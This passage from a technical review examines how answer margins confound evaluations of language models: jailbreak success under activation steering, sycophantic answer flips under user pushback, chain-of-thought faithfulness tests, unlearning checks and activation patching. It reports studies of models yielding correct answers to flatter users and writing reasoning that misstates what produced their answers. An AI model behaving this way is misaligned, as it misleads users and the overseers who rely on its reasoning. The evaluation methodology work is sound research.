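Random internal disturbances of the same size produced compliance on no more than 12 per cent of requests. The altered Llama model was also more vulnerable than the original to an automated attack on the text of 25 requests, which succeeded on 52 per cent with the altered model and 16 per cent with the original.

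Models that behave the same can have different refusal margins, so smaller margins in the altered versions could explain part of the difference. However, the training worked against smaller margins by penalising refusal margins below 0.5 per token on undisturbed harmful requests, as well as changes from the original model's token probabilities. It also directly trained the altered versions to comply under the chosen vector, a vector that barely affected the originals. A larger displacement under the same disturbance therefore probably explains much of the difference, and it can't be detected by measuring margins on undisturbed requests.

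The altered models show that such a gap is possible, but they don't show that it is common. Jiang and colleagues also tested four publicly released models with safety training, and only Qwen2.5-7B stood out. It complied with 16 of 60 requests when they pushed its activations in the harmful direction, compared with 8 under a random push of the same size.

### The missing comparison at equal margins

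None of these five studies compares jailbreak resistance at matched refusal margins. Park and colleagues measured margins after the attack, and Biroli estimated barriers from requests that were already perturbed. Maple and colleagues recorded only whether replies were unsafe. Chen and colleagues studied how training moves the margin, and Jiang and colleagues compared models with similar behaviour.

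Park and colleagues could make the comparison by also recording each model's whole-reply margin on the plain version of every request. They could then sort the 720 outcomes into bands by starting margin and compare the models' success rates within each band.

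## Does yielding to users or hints shrink once uncertainty is held fixed?

Models yield to users less often when their answers have low uncertainty, but in most studies much of the yielding remains after researchers control for uncertainty. Restricting a comparison of seven models to questions on which all sampled answers agreed lowered the average yielding rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

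### When changing an answer is reasonable

Giving way can be a sensible response to disagreement, although researchers often report the flip rate in a pushback test as a measure of sycophancy. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60 per cent and answer B 40 per cent. The user, who is right twice as often as wrong when choosing between the two, says B. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A fall from 1.5 to 0.75, so the model should switch. If A had started at 99 per cent, the odds would fall from 99 to 49.5, and the model should keep its answer. The objection reduces A's lead by 0.7 logits in both cases, which is more than the first lead (0.4) and much less than the second (4.6).

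*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately counts cases where a model abandons a correct answer though the user offers no new information and cases where it corrects a wrong answer after the user supplies relevant evidence. This separates harmful changes from useful ones but doesn't hold the margin fixed, because a correct answer can still have a small margin.

### Keeping only unanimous answers

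Guo and colleagues measured uncertainty before the pushback, using the entropy of repeated answers to each question. In the pushback test, the model chose an answer from four options, including the correct one. The user then offered a new, wrong option and asked the model to choose between that option and its first answer. The table shows how often each model switched, first on all questions and then only on those where its sampled answers had all agreed.

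| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 43.2 → 37.1% | 37.6 → 32.2% | 19.8 → 13.5% | 29.3 → 22.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0 → 39.9% | 26.7 → 26.2% | 12.4 → 11.8% | 14.5 → 14.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 25.2 → 25.2% | 25.0 → 23.2% | 8.3 → 7.4% | 7.6 → 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 52.3 → 48.9% | 47.0 → 45.0% | 22.7 → 20.0% | 44.3 → 40.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13.1 → 10.4% | 11.0 → 10.9% | 7.8 → 5.6% | 4.7 → 4.9% |
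| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 → 24.9% | 27.6 → 24.3% | 9.9 → 7.0% | 13.3 → 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.1 → 16.6% | 11.5 → 9.8% | 7.1 → 5.5% | 20.4 → 13.9% |
| Average | 31.3 → 29.0% | 26.6 → 24.5% | 12.6 → 10.1% | 19.2 → 16.2% |

Between 80 and 93 per cent of the average rate remained once uncertainty was held fixed. Uncertainty may still have a large effect on a given question. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 77.2 per cent of the economics questions it was uncertain about and 7.0 per cent of the others. Its overall rate barely moved because it was uncertain on only about 4 per cent of the questions.

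The ranking of the models also changed little. Six of the 84 comparisons between two models on the same subject reversed, all between neighbours in the ranking. But keeping only unanimous questions can still remove a sizeable gap between two models. In business, GPT-5.4 switched 5.9 points more often than Gemma 3 on all questions, but 0.2 points less often on unanimous ones. Each model had its own set of unanimous questions, so even these comparisons don't test both models on the same set.

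Guo and colleagues call switching on unanimous questions "pure sycophancy". That label is too strong, partly because the user in these tests asked the model to consider an alternative and re-evaluate the question, but never said that the model was wrong. A model could change its answer in response to that request without being sycophantic. Messages in which the user or an expert endorsed the alternative generally produced more switching.

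The unanimous group also mixes very different margins, since a model can give 100 identical answers with a lead of only 3.5 logits. A suggestion that moved the margin by 6 logits would overturn that lead but not a 10-logit lead.

Yielding also depends on how plausible the user's suggestion is. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues suggested the wrong option that the model had chosen most often when it saw all ten options. They also made the other wrong options more plausible. Models then switched more often, even on unanimous questions.

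### Comparing models at equal leads

With open models, researchers can measure the lead directly. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. They sorted each version's correct answers into fifths by how far each answer led the wrong option that the user would name.

When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, flip rates fell steeply as the output margin grew. Across fifths sorted by margin, the shift this sentence caused varied by at most a factor of two or three, while the margin itself grew several-fold. Assistants flipped less often than base models because their margins were larger, not because the sentence caused a smaller shift.

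When the user said the same sentence after the model had answered, the assistants changed their answers on 61 to 100 per cent of questions, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the sentence came first. Every assistant-trained version of OLMo 2 changed its answer on all of the fifth of questions where it had been firmest. Qwen 2.5 Instruct was an exception, changing nearly all of its loosest fifth of answers but only about a quarter of its firmest fifth.

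A bare objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", also affected assistants more than base models with similar leads. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test abandoned almost none of the fifth of their answers with the largest leads, while the released assistants abandoned 6 to 52 per cent. Holding the lead fixed therefore exposed an effect of training on yielding in conversation, which larger leads partly hide in overall flip rates.

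Yao and colleagues call switching compliance when it doesn't depend on the lead, because a model responding to evidence should switch less often when its answer is firmer. But a flip rate near 100 per cent in every quintile of lead could also mean that the push exceeded even the largest leads. That would still be a very strong reaction to a sentence that contains no argument. Yao and colleagues also measured the leads on the question alone, and a model's lead may change once it has stated its answer.

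De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, split the difference between two models into starting margin and response to pressure. Let $S_0$ be the true answer's lead over a false one, $S_1$ the lead under pressure and $\Delta = S_1 - S_0$. For a base model and the assistant made from it,

$$S_1^{\text{assistant}} - S_1^{\text{base}} = (S_0^{\text{assistant}} - S_0^{\text{base}}) + (\Delta^{\text{assistant}} - \Delta^{\text{base}})$$

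De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models on two-option questions, including 23 pairs of a base model and its assistant version. In the median case, the assistant started with a lead 10.75 logits larger than the base model's, but pressure reduced its lead by 2.67 logits more. Much of this reflects the larger scale of the assistants' logits. When the researchers divided by the spread of each model's own margins, the assistants still had clearly larger leads, but their response to pressure was indistinguishable from that of the base models.

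On the same items, flip rates fell from 23.3 per cent in base models to 16.3 per cent in assistants. De Marez and colleagues also sorted the items by the average of the two models' margins and found a fall in every quarter of the items. Within each quarter, however, the assistant could still have a much larger margin than the base model, and that difference might explain the fall.

A larger typical lead didn't always reduce flips. When the user offered money for the false answer, assistants flipped only 0.7 percentage points less often than base models. They kept 327 answers that the base models flipped on, but flipped on 301 that the base models kept.

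### Half of the effect came from unanimous items

Huang and Zhang tested frontier models whose logits are not public. They replayed a model's earlier answer with and without one line of pushback, and took the difference in flip rates as the effect of that line. This subtracts the changes that would have happened anyway. On some long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26 per cent of its answers when asked again without pushback.

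On 240 short moral scenarios, ten models were much easier to sway when their own sampled answers were split. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on split scenarios than on those where all 21 samples agreed. But there were so many unanimous scenarios that they still accounted for 53 to 61 per cent of the total effect in the three most affected models.

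In Claude Sonnet 5, for example, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten most divided items and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. The overall effect was 25.5 points, which describes neither group well. Some unanimous items may still have had only moderate margins.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the wording of the pushback affected the ranking of models far more than uncertainty did. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated an opposing opinion, but by only 4.7 when the user said "I don't think your answer is right". The ten models' rankings under opinions and under objections were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01).

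A flip rate also counts corrections and mistakes together. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. Under the fairly confident opinion, it abandoned wrong answers 51 points more often than correct ones, so yielding tended to improve its answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead abandoned correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, usually without showing any new calculation.

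### Two confounds that are not confidence

Some distortions come from the test's wording and would remain at equal margins. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined the SycEval benchmark, which had reported more yielding to objections made before a model answers than to those made after.

Another difference was that, in the benchmark's two mildest versions, only the early objection named an answer. When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to the later objection, the share of replies that matched the user's answer rose by 14 to 49 percentage points in five tests. Once both objections named an answer, models yielded less to the early objection than to the later one in three of the five tests, the reverse of SycEval's result.

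Starting margins can't explain the effect of naming an answer, because both versions of the later objection followed the same question. Part of the increase may come from the scoring. Gupta and colleagues counted a model as following the user only if it switched to the chosen target, but a model that gives way to an objection that names no answer can switch to any other option.

The other confound was the position of the instruction on how to format the reply. On the same 36 multiple-choice questions, moving this instruction from the pushback to the original question raised yielding by 19.0 points in one small Qwen model and lowered it by 7.8 points in another. The instruction's wording also changed slightly. Changing the question could also alter the starting margin, which could account for part of the effect.

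### Confidence in reasoning models

Results from reasoning models, which write a long chain of steps before answering, are evidence against relying on a simple confidence score. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine such models with eight successive messages, including doubts, insults and wrong suggestions. Seven of the nine kept an average accuracy of 95 to 99 per cent on questions they had first answered correctly. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy but the lowest accuracy under pressure, 86.3 per cent.

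Confidence barely predicted whether an answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.57. It was also only weakly related to flips. Li and colleagues divided 579 correct answers into thirds by confidence:

| Confidence | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | 9.3% |
| Middle third | 6.7% |
| Highest third | 6.2% |

The difference between the highest and lowest thirds is 3.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 8 if the answers are independent. Adjusting for this score would therefore change little.

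This doesn't show that the underlying margin is unimportant, because the score measures it poorly. Li and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of all the tokens in "The correct answer: X", most of which are fixed wording. If each token of the fixed wording has a probability of 1, an answer letter with a probability of 0.5 gets a score of 0.87, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.98. The scores were tightly bunched, averaging 93.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

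Like any margin on a final answer letter, the score also partly reflects how clearly the written reasoning settled the question. Sampling the whole reasoning process many times would be a fairer test.

### Can an answer survive damaged reasoning because the model knows it?

Developers and auditors read a model's written reasoning to check how it reached an answer. This helps only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning it reflects what produced the answer. One common test is to damage the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning "necessary" if changing it changes the answer.

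A correct answer may survive misleading reasoning because the reasoning had no effect on the model, or because the model already strongly favored that answer. If the reasoning cuts the correct answer's lead by 3 logits, an answer that led by 5 logits on the question alone survives, and one that led by 1 flips. The reasoning influenced the model equally in both cases, but the test would classify it as necessary only on the harder question.

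Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They tested five models that answer questions about images, all trained from the same base model. They began each model's reasoning with a misleading passage, let the model continue, and checked whether the probability of the correct option under an ordinary prompt predicted which answers would be correct after the misleading start.

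| Model | AUROC of initial probability |
|---|---|
| SpaceR | 0.945 |
| Video-R1 | 0.883 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 0.805 |
| Vision-R1 | 0.637 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 0.611 |

Initial confidence therefore predicted survival very well in SpaceR but only slightly in VLAA-Thinker. In Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, the misleading passage pushed the probability of the correct option close to zero, so even a confident answer had little protection. The higher figures may overstate the role of confidence, because the comparison seems to include questions that the models got wrong from the start, which a low initial probability would easily identify.

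The models that best resisted the misleading passage also tended to write reasoning that disagreed with their final answers. Zhao and colleagues call these answers unfaithful, but say they measure only whether the reasoning and the answer agree. A model that recognises the right answer in the image and overrides the testers' false passage would also fail this test.

### A faithfulness score that pointed the wrong way

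Bentham and colleagues showed in 2024 that unfaithfulness scores based on changes of answer largely tracked the models' accuracy. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examined this link for individual answers, using explanations that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful.

They studied a standard score that deletes one step of the reasoning at a time. If the reasoning has $T$ steps and $a$ is the model's answer, the score is the average change in the answer's probability:

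$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a \mid \text{all steps except } i)\right|$$

A high score should mean that the answer depends on the reasoning, and therefore that the reasoning is faithful. Against the human labels, the score had an AUROC of 0.349, worse than guessing. Among correct answers, faithful explanations scored lower on average (0.230) than unfaithful ones (0.405). Among wrong answers, the AUROC was 0.470, close to chance.

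Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. If it has instead written a justification for an answer it couldn't derive, deleting a step may do more damage. Their score would then measure how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is an honest account.

The probability scale could add to the problem. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and deleting a step reduces the preferred answer's lead by 1 logit. That answer's probability falls by 0.011 if the lead drops from 5 logits to 4, but by 0.231 if it drops from 1 to 0. The step contributes the same number of logits in both cases, but counts about 20 times as much towards the score when the lead is small. Measuring the change in logits and comparing explanations at equal margins would show how much of the reversed result comes from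 this.

Angdembay and colleagues also tested reasoning written after a hint. They took problems a model had answered wrongly, suggested the correct answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. The deletion score again ranked cases in the wrong direction, with AUROCs of 0.389 for a Llama model and 0.251 for a Qwen model.

The hint may not have caused some of these switches. When the models tried the same problems once more without it, they solved 59 per cent of them. A test of hint-following therefore needs reruns without the hint as a control, especially on problems where the model's answer varies.

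Uncertainty doesn't affect every faithfulness measure in the same way. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that its final-answer measure of unfaithfulness rose with the entropy of that answer in every model and dataset, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. Its measure for the whole chain of reasoning showed no clear link to entropy. An adjustment for uncertainty that works for one faithfulness score may therefore be wrong for another.

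For tests that damage the reasoning, the most useful margin to hold fixed is the answer's margin without any reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes how to estimate it in open models by blocking the answer's access to the written steps and reading the probabilities that the prompt alone produces. Testers could group questions by this margin before damaging the reasoning, then check whether some models' answers still depend on their reasoning more than others' do within each group.

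## Do unlearning checks measure missing knowledge or a strongly suppressed answer?

Many unlearning checks can't distinguish missing knowledge from a strongly suppressed answer. A model may fail to give an answer because it doesn't know it, or because training has made it much less likely than other answers. A check that only tests whether the answer stays hidden gives its best scores to the models that suppress it most. Comparing the model with one that never learned the fact often reveals the difference, because common unlearning methods make the answer much less likely than it is in the model that never learned it.

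### The never-taught model and the usual checks

A developer who has to remove someone's private details from a model could retrain it from scratch without them. That is too expensive for a large model, so unlearning methods adjust the trained model instead. Gradient ascent trains it to do worse on the unwanted material. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same but limits the change by comparing the model with its original version. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's activations on that material towards a random direction. Ideally, each method produces a model that behaves like a never-taught model, meaning one retrained without the material.

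A model that was never taught a category can still sort some messages into it correctly. Wu and Lim (2026), in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, retrained a model that sorts bank customers' messages, leaving out every example of four types of request. It still sorted between a fifth and a third of the messages of those types correctly, because it could infer the answer from the category names. When meaningless codes replaced the names, it got none right. With the original names, then, an unlearned model that scored zero would be further from the ideal of a never-taught model than one that scored 25 per cent.

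Testers check unlearning by rewording the question, measuring how fast the model relearns the material, or probing its activations for the answer. Some also try to restore the answer by editing those activations while the model runs.

### Why survival tests reward excess suppression

Suppose testers ask a question with 12 possible answers in many different wordings. A model that was never taught the answer and guesses at random is right about 8 per cent of the time. A model that knows the answer but always ranks it last is never right, so its lower score makes it appear to know less than the model that was never taught.

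Suppose an answer trails the top output by 4 logits in a model that was never taught it and by 25 logits in a model that unlearned it. A rewording that raises the answer by 5 logits would make it the top output only in the never-taught model.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) shows that suppressing an answer can mislead an unlearning test. Yang and Yeung took models that had learned invented facts and subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers, which hid the knowledge without removing it. Their test rejects a model that assigns higher probability to the facts it was meant to forget than to similar facts it never saw. It rejected all 45 original models but accepted 28 of the 45 suppressed versions, because it doesn't penalize answers for being too unlikely. A stricter set of output tests also required the answers to be about as likely as in a retrained model.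 It still accepted 12 suppressed versions, because the subtraction happened to leave their answers near that likelihood.

Tests that reword the question can also miss knowledge that a different prompt would reveal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning mainly suppressed the standard phrase that introduces an answer. When the testers supplied that phrase, the model completed it with the supposedly forgotten name about 90 per cent of the time.

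### Testing the checks on models with known contents

Kaleem tested several checks on models whose knowledge was known in advance. The facts were the birth cities of 156 invented people, drawn from 12 real cities. Of these people, 48 were to be forgotten and 60 remembered, and the other 48 served as controls that no model ever saw. Kaleem built three kinds of reference model from each of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B:

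- The *present* model learned the cities of the 108 people and answered almost every question correctly.
- The *absent* model had the same training without the 48 people to be forgotten. It named their cities correctly 2 to 6 per cent of the time, no better than chance.
- The *suppressed* model began as the present model and then went through NPO with its lower layers frozen. Those layers compute exactly what they did before, so any information they held about the cities is still there.

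Unlearning usually damages a model as it removes facts, so Kaleem compared models at a similar stage. Each model had to answer correctly at most 15 per cent of the questions it was meant to forget, keep at least 80 per cent of its accuracy on those it was meant to remember, and predict ordinary text nearly as well as before. Few ordinary unlearning runs met all three conditions. RMU met them only on Qwen3, and most of the NPO runs on Qwen3 qualified only after Kaleem relaxed the third condition.

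Questions could not separate the suppressed models from the absent ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 for the original wording and 0.51 to 0.58 for new wording. The internal checks separated them much better, as the suppressed column below shows. The other columns show how two unlearning methods scored on the same checks. Every AUROC compares a model with the absent one.

| Measure, on Qwen3 | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
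|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last layer (AUROC) | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Answer read from the middle layers (AUROC) | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain (AUROC) | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the answer, nats below the absent model | 58–61 | 23–46 | 8 |

Kaleem measured the relearning gain by retraining each model on half of the forgotten people and recording how much its accuracy rose on the other half. The relearning range for the suppressed models also covers GPT-2.

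The checks give conflicting results for NPO and RMU. A probe detects almost no remaining knowledge, but the RMU model relearns far more readily than the absent model. Kaleem says the same of NPO, but on weaker evidence. With 48 people per model, an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.61 is within two standard errors of chance, and Kaleem measured relearning in only one absent model per family.

### An answer less likely than ignorance would make it

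The output probabilities gave the clearest signal. The table shows the average log-probability of the correct city in GPT-2, in nats (natural-log units), so a drop of 1 nat means the city is about 2.7 times less likely. It also splits each model's drop below the absent model into general damage, which is the drop for the control people, and the extra drop specific to the forgotten people.

| GPT-2 model | Average log-probability | General damage | Extra drop |
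|---|---|---|---|
| Absent (never taught) | −9.0 | – | – |
| Suppressed, only the last layer trained | −46 | 14.1 | 22.7 |
| Suppressed, last three layers trained | −28 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| NPO, first run | −33 | 15.9 | 7.8 |
| NPO, second run | −36 | 16.8 | 9.7 |

A model that never learned where someone was born should not give the true city an unusually low probability. If a model does so after unlearning, its weights must still single out that person or that city, so the low probability is a trace of the training that unlearning was supposed to remove. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes a similar trace inside models after gradient ascent, where activations for forgotten material lie far from those for material the model never saw.

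General damage accounts for about two thirds of NPO's drop on GPT-2, so comparing −33 with −9 greatly overstates how much of the effect is specific to the forgotten people. Measuring the extra drop for the forgotten people requires comparing them with the control people. This extra drop was still clearly above zero in every unlearned model. For RMU on Qwen3, it made up nearly all of a much smaller total drop.

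The extra drop doesn't show that a model still contains information about which city is right, because NPO could have made all 12 cities unlikely for a forgotten person. That would show only that the model recognises the name. Comparing the true city with the other 11 for the same person would show which is the case. If the true city is consistently the least likely, anyone who sees the probabilities can identify it.

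The comparison also needs a real never-taught model rather than a theoretical one. Spreading the probability evenly over 12 cities would give each a log-probability of −2.5, but the never-taught GPT-2 averaged −9.0. Retraining adds some noise. When Yang and Yeung retrained their reference models several times, 90 per cent of facts typically moved by less than about 0.9 nats, although the figure was 2.9 in one model family. Gaps of 8 nats or more are well outside that range.

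Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung as having found the same over-suppression, with a gap of 2.8 nats, but in that result the *loss* was 2.8 nats below the never-taught level, which means the answer was more likely than if it had never been taught. Those models matched a retrained model on the wordings used in training but still retained the facts in new wordings. In a separate result, Yang and Yeung did find that gradient ascent and NPO made answers much less likely than they were under the retrained model.

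### When low confidence counts as forgetting

A model that has unlearned a fact can also still know related facts that imply it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) had two chat models unlearn 200 facts and then asked them about related ones. A stronger model read the related facts that each chat model still confirmed and rated from 0 to 5 how well they implied the unlearned fact. The unlearning score is the average percentage fall in this rating.

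After unlearning, for example, one model no longer answered with confidence that the architects B+H had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still answered that B+H was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. Accounting for such links lowered the unlearning score by at least a fifth in most settings.

The result depended on the confidence threshold for counting a linked fact. Wei and colleagues normally allowed an entropy of up to 1 bit over the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". A stricter limit excluded more low-confidence facts and made unlearning look more effective.

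In the Brookfield example, unlearning raised the entropy of the link between the architects and the property company from 0.13 to 0.51 bits. If the uncertainty was between only two answers, the probability of "yes" fell from about 98 to 89 per cent. Under a limit of 0.5 bits, that link would count as gone and the chain as broken, although "yes" still led by 2 logits. A strict limit therefore counts a smaller margin as missing knowledge.

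### Restoring a forgotten class of images

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore what 12 unlearning methods had removed from an image classifier. They first found internal features that were specific to one class, such as birds. While the unlearned model processed a bird photograph, they changed each feature from its current value $u$ according to its value $o$ in the original model:

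$$u + 10\,(o - u)$$

If unlearning had reduced a feature's strength from 1 to 0, this would set it to 10. Jang and colleagues interpret a rise in accuracy on the forgotten class as a sign that unlearning suppressed the class without deleting it.

Most methods failed this test, but so did retraining. A model retrained on the other nine classes recognised no birds before the edit and 96 to 99.6 per cent of them afterwards, depending on the layer. On a second set of photographs, where the forgotten class was petrol pumps, the range after the edit was 43 to 99 per cent.

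Jang and colleagues conclude that retraining leaves features from earlier training in place. That is plausible, because their retrained model started from a network already trained on a huge collection of photographs, so it can't stand in for a model that was never taught those features. But the edit also supplies the missing information by copying it from the original model and greatly amplifying it. A high restoration rate shows that the later layers respond to the copied features, but it doesn't show that the unlearned model could still produce them. A model trained from scratch without birds would help separate these explanations.

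A low restoration rate is also ambiguous. EU-K, which resets some layers, had a rate of 0 per cent throughout. This could mean that the features are gone, or that the reset layers no longer respond to them in the same way.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, handle the baseline better. They try to recover a forgotten class by training only the classifier's last layer on synthetic data, then subtract the recovery score of a model retrained without the class. Several unlearning methods left the class substantially recoverable, but only some of them left it more recoverable than it was in the retrained model.

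### Does suppression depth explain slow relearning?

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose scoring unlearning by how long a model takes to relearn. They retrain it on the forgotten data and add up its excess error at every step:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left(E_t - E_{\min}\right)$$

$E_t$ is the error after $t$ steps and $E_{\min}$ is the lowest error the model can reach. A longer delay earns a better score.

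The starting point affects this score directly. Suppose the error is a loss measured in nats, and relearning removes 10 per cent of the excess loss at each step. A model that starts with an excess of 9 nats has a total delay of about 90, and one that starts with 36 nats has a delay of about 360. Both relearn at the same rate, but the more heavily suppressed model scores four times as high. Tran and Woo prove that, for gradient descent on a convex loss, the delay is at most the starting excess multiplied by a measure of how hard the loss is to minimise. They want the score to reflect both quantities, but combining them makes it a poor test of whether knowledge is missing.

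Subtracting the starting point afterwards doesn't reliably fix this. Wu and Lim tracked the probability of the correct answer during relearning in unlearned and retrained versions of the same models. The unlearned Qwen3.5-9B started ahead of the retrained version, at 0.61 against 0.48, and had a higher average over relearning. It gained about 0.05 less than the retrained version from its starting point, but about 0.10 more as a share of the room left to improve, so the same run supports either conclusion depending on how the gain is measured. The unlearned Apertus-8B started lower than its retrained version but gained more by both measures, which is better evidence of leftover knowledge.

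Accuracy raises a similar problem because it can fall below chance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a model that scored 19.6 per cent on four-option questions after unlearning and 36.9 per cent after relearning. Nearly a third of that gain only brought the model back to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

How far the answer is pushed down can't fully explain differences in relearning. In Kaleem's Qwen3 results, the suppressed models had pushed the answer down furthest but relearned more readily than the NPO models. The RMU models had pushed it down least and relearned most readily. One possible reason is that suppression can be a single shift shared by many facts, so retraining on a few undoes it for all.

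Lee, Foote and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until their outputs hardly differed. When both were retrained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. All three started at nearly the same depth, so the difference must come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

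This doesn't show how much extra depth would slow relearning. General damage can also slow relearning, even when the knowledge isn't missing. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that models whose general abilities had collapsed recovered little, whereas two RMU versions with more targeted changes regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a class of handwritten digits produced less of it after relearning than a generator retrained without it. Missing knowledge alone can't explain this difference, because the retrained generator had never learned the class.

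### A comparison at matched depth

None of these studies varied depth and knowledge separately. The experiment proposed here would do so, using four versions of one language model and a set of invented facts like Kaleem's.

| | Answers at the never-taught level | Answers 25 nats lower |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the facts | Train the model to copy a never-taught model's outputs, as Lee and colleagues did | Then lower the answers further |
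| Never learned the facts | Retrain without the facts | Then lower the answers further |

For each person, the extra push must lower the scores of all 12 cities equally. If it lowered only the true city's score, the never-taught model would learn which city was correct.

Before relearning, the testers would measure each true city's log-probability in several new wordings and match facts across the versions to within about 1 nat, which is roughly the noise from retraining. They would also use control people and ordinary text to check that the versions at each depth had similar general damage. They would then retrain every version on the same half of the facts, at several learning rates, and record the true cities' log-probabilities for the other half at every step.

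If the never-taught model learns the facts more slowly after the extra push, then depth or the damage that comes with it slows learning even without hidden knowledge. Comparing the control people would help show which of the two is responsible. If the model that was taught the facts relearns them faster than the never-taught model learns them at the same depth, some of its knowledge survived. An unlearning method could then get credit for removing knowledge only if its models relearned as slowly as never-taught models pushed to the same depth.

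The unmatched delay is the right measure of how long an attacker would need to recover the facts, because depth is part of how the method protects them.

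## Can the margin make a component look causal, or hide that it is?

The margin can do both when researchers judge a component by whether changing it flips the model's answer. A component that shifts the logits by the same amount on every prompt looks causal where the margin is small and irrelevant where it is large. Measuring the shift in logits avoids this, but a common way of rescaling the shift makes it depend on the margin again.

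### One patching experiment from start to finish

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary". They patched attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The experiment takes three runs:

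1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer is now "John".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researchers overwrite the activations of a few heads with those from the clean run.

The metric in each run is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted one. The result is rescaled so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means a full return to the clean run. Patching the S-Inhibition heads, which normally make later heads pay less attention to the repeated name, scored 1.04, so restoring these few heads was enough to bring back the clean answer.

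The score also depends on how the researchers corrupt the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the second "John" instead of swapping the name, the same patch scored only 0.49. They suspect the noise also disrupted the heads that copy the name to the output.

### How the margin distorts flip counts

Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see which components the answer needs. Suppose such a patch has the same effect on every prompt, lowering the logit difference by 2. An answer with a margin of 1 flips, because it ends up 1 logit behind, but an answer with a margin of 5 still leads by 3.

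Flip counts can also make one component look solely responsible for an effect that several share. Suppose five heads each add 1 logit to an answer's lead and the rest of the model subtracts 0.5, so the lead is 4.5 logits. Deleting any one head doesn't flip the answer. If researchers delete the heads one after another, the answer flips only when they delete the last one, whichever head that is.

Reporting the change in margin as well as the flips helps separate these possibilities. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, did this for a version of GPT-2 that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. They replaced those vectors with random noise at several stages of training, and the noise changed fewer answers as training went on. Larger margins alone could explain that. But in a group of 68 questions that they followed closely, the noise also reduced the margin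 less, with the median drop shrinking from 1.71 nats to 0.20, so larger margins can't be the whole explanation.

### Normalised recovery can reverse the trap

The rescaled score in the GPT-2 experiment is normalised recovery. With LD for the logit difference, the formula is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the two answers are the model's top two outputs on both prompts, the denominator is the sum of the clean and corrupted prompts' margins. A patch with a fixed effect in logits therefore scores higher when those margins are small. The table shows a patch that raises the logit difference by 1 on each of two prompt pairs.

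| | Close pair | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, clean | 0.3 | 2 |
| Logit difference, corrupted | −0.2 | −2 |
| Logit difference, patched | 0.8 | −1 |
| Denominator | 0.5 | 4 |
| Normalised recovery | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Does the answer flip? | Yes | No |

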